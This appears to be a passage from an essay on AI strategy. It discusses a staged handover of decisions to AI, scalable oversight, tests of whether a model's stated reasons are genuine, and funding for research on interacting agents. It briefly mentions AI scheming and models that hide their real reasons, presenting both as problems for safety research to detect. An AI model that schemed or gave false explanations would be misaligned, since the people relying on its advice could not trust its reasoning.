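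A handover could happen in stages. If the AI systems were ready for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems could be trusted with them. Meanwhile, a good forecaster would help those people decide. The AI systems could also use coordination to buy more time for safety work, for instance by helping arrange an agreement with a foreign rival. Redwood Research tentatively guesses that the chance of success is above 90% if the handover starts well and the systems have a small lead, such as one month, over other dangers. But starting well is most of the difficulty. The estimate also assumes that other technical work has already dealt with scheming, so good judgement can't replace alignment.

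Research on supervising AI could improve both alignment and judgement. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects scalable oversight to help most where feedback is poor. Forecasting, policy and philosophy generally have worse feedback than building new technology, so better oversight might improve AI's advice more than its engineering. That would be useful if AI's ability to build things is growing faster than people's understanding of the consequences.

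A smaller project could test whether the reasons models give for their answers are the real ones. The engineer could ask a model why it gave an answer, change the factor it cited, and see whether the answer changed. Suppose an adviser forecasts that a laboratory will pause and cites a recent accident as the reason. If it gives the same forecast when she removes the accident from its information, its explanation is probably wrong. Coefficient Giving listed this kind of test among the projects it wanted to fund. A minister could use the results to decide how much to trust an adviser's reasoning, and a laboratory could use them to look for models that hide their real reasons.

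Research on groups of AI agents also contributes to both technical safety and coordination. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million each to study the risks when many agents from different developers interact. This is technical safety research, but Alder and Birch would need the same knowledge before they let their agents negotiate. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* invited work on agents that agree on boundaries they will all respect, without having to combine everyone's preferences into one goal. Those boundaries would still protect each party if the rest of the negotiation failed.

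A project that serves both routes has two chances to be useful. If it were two-thirds as valuable to each route as the engineer's more specialised projects, it would be worth 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 points, more than either specialised project. But if trying to please both ministers and laboratories made it only a third as valuable to each, it would be worth 0.01 points and she would do better to specialise. She could find out fairly early which case is more likely by asking one person from each group what they would do with the results.
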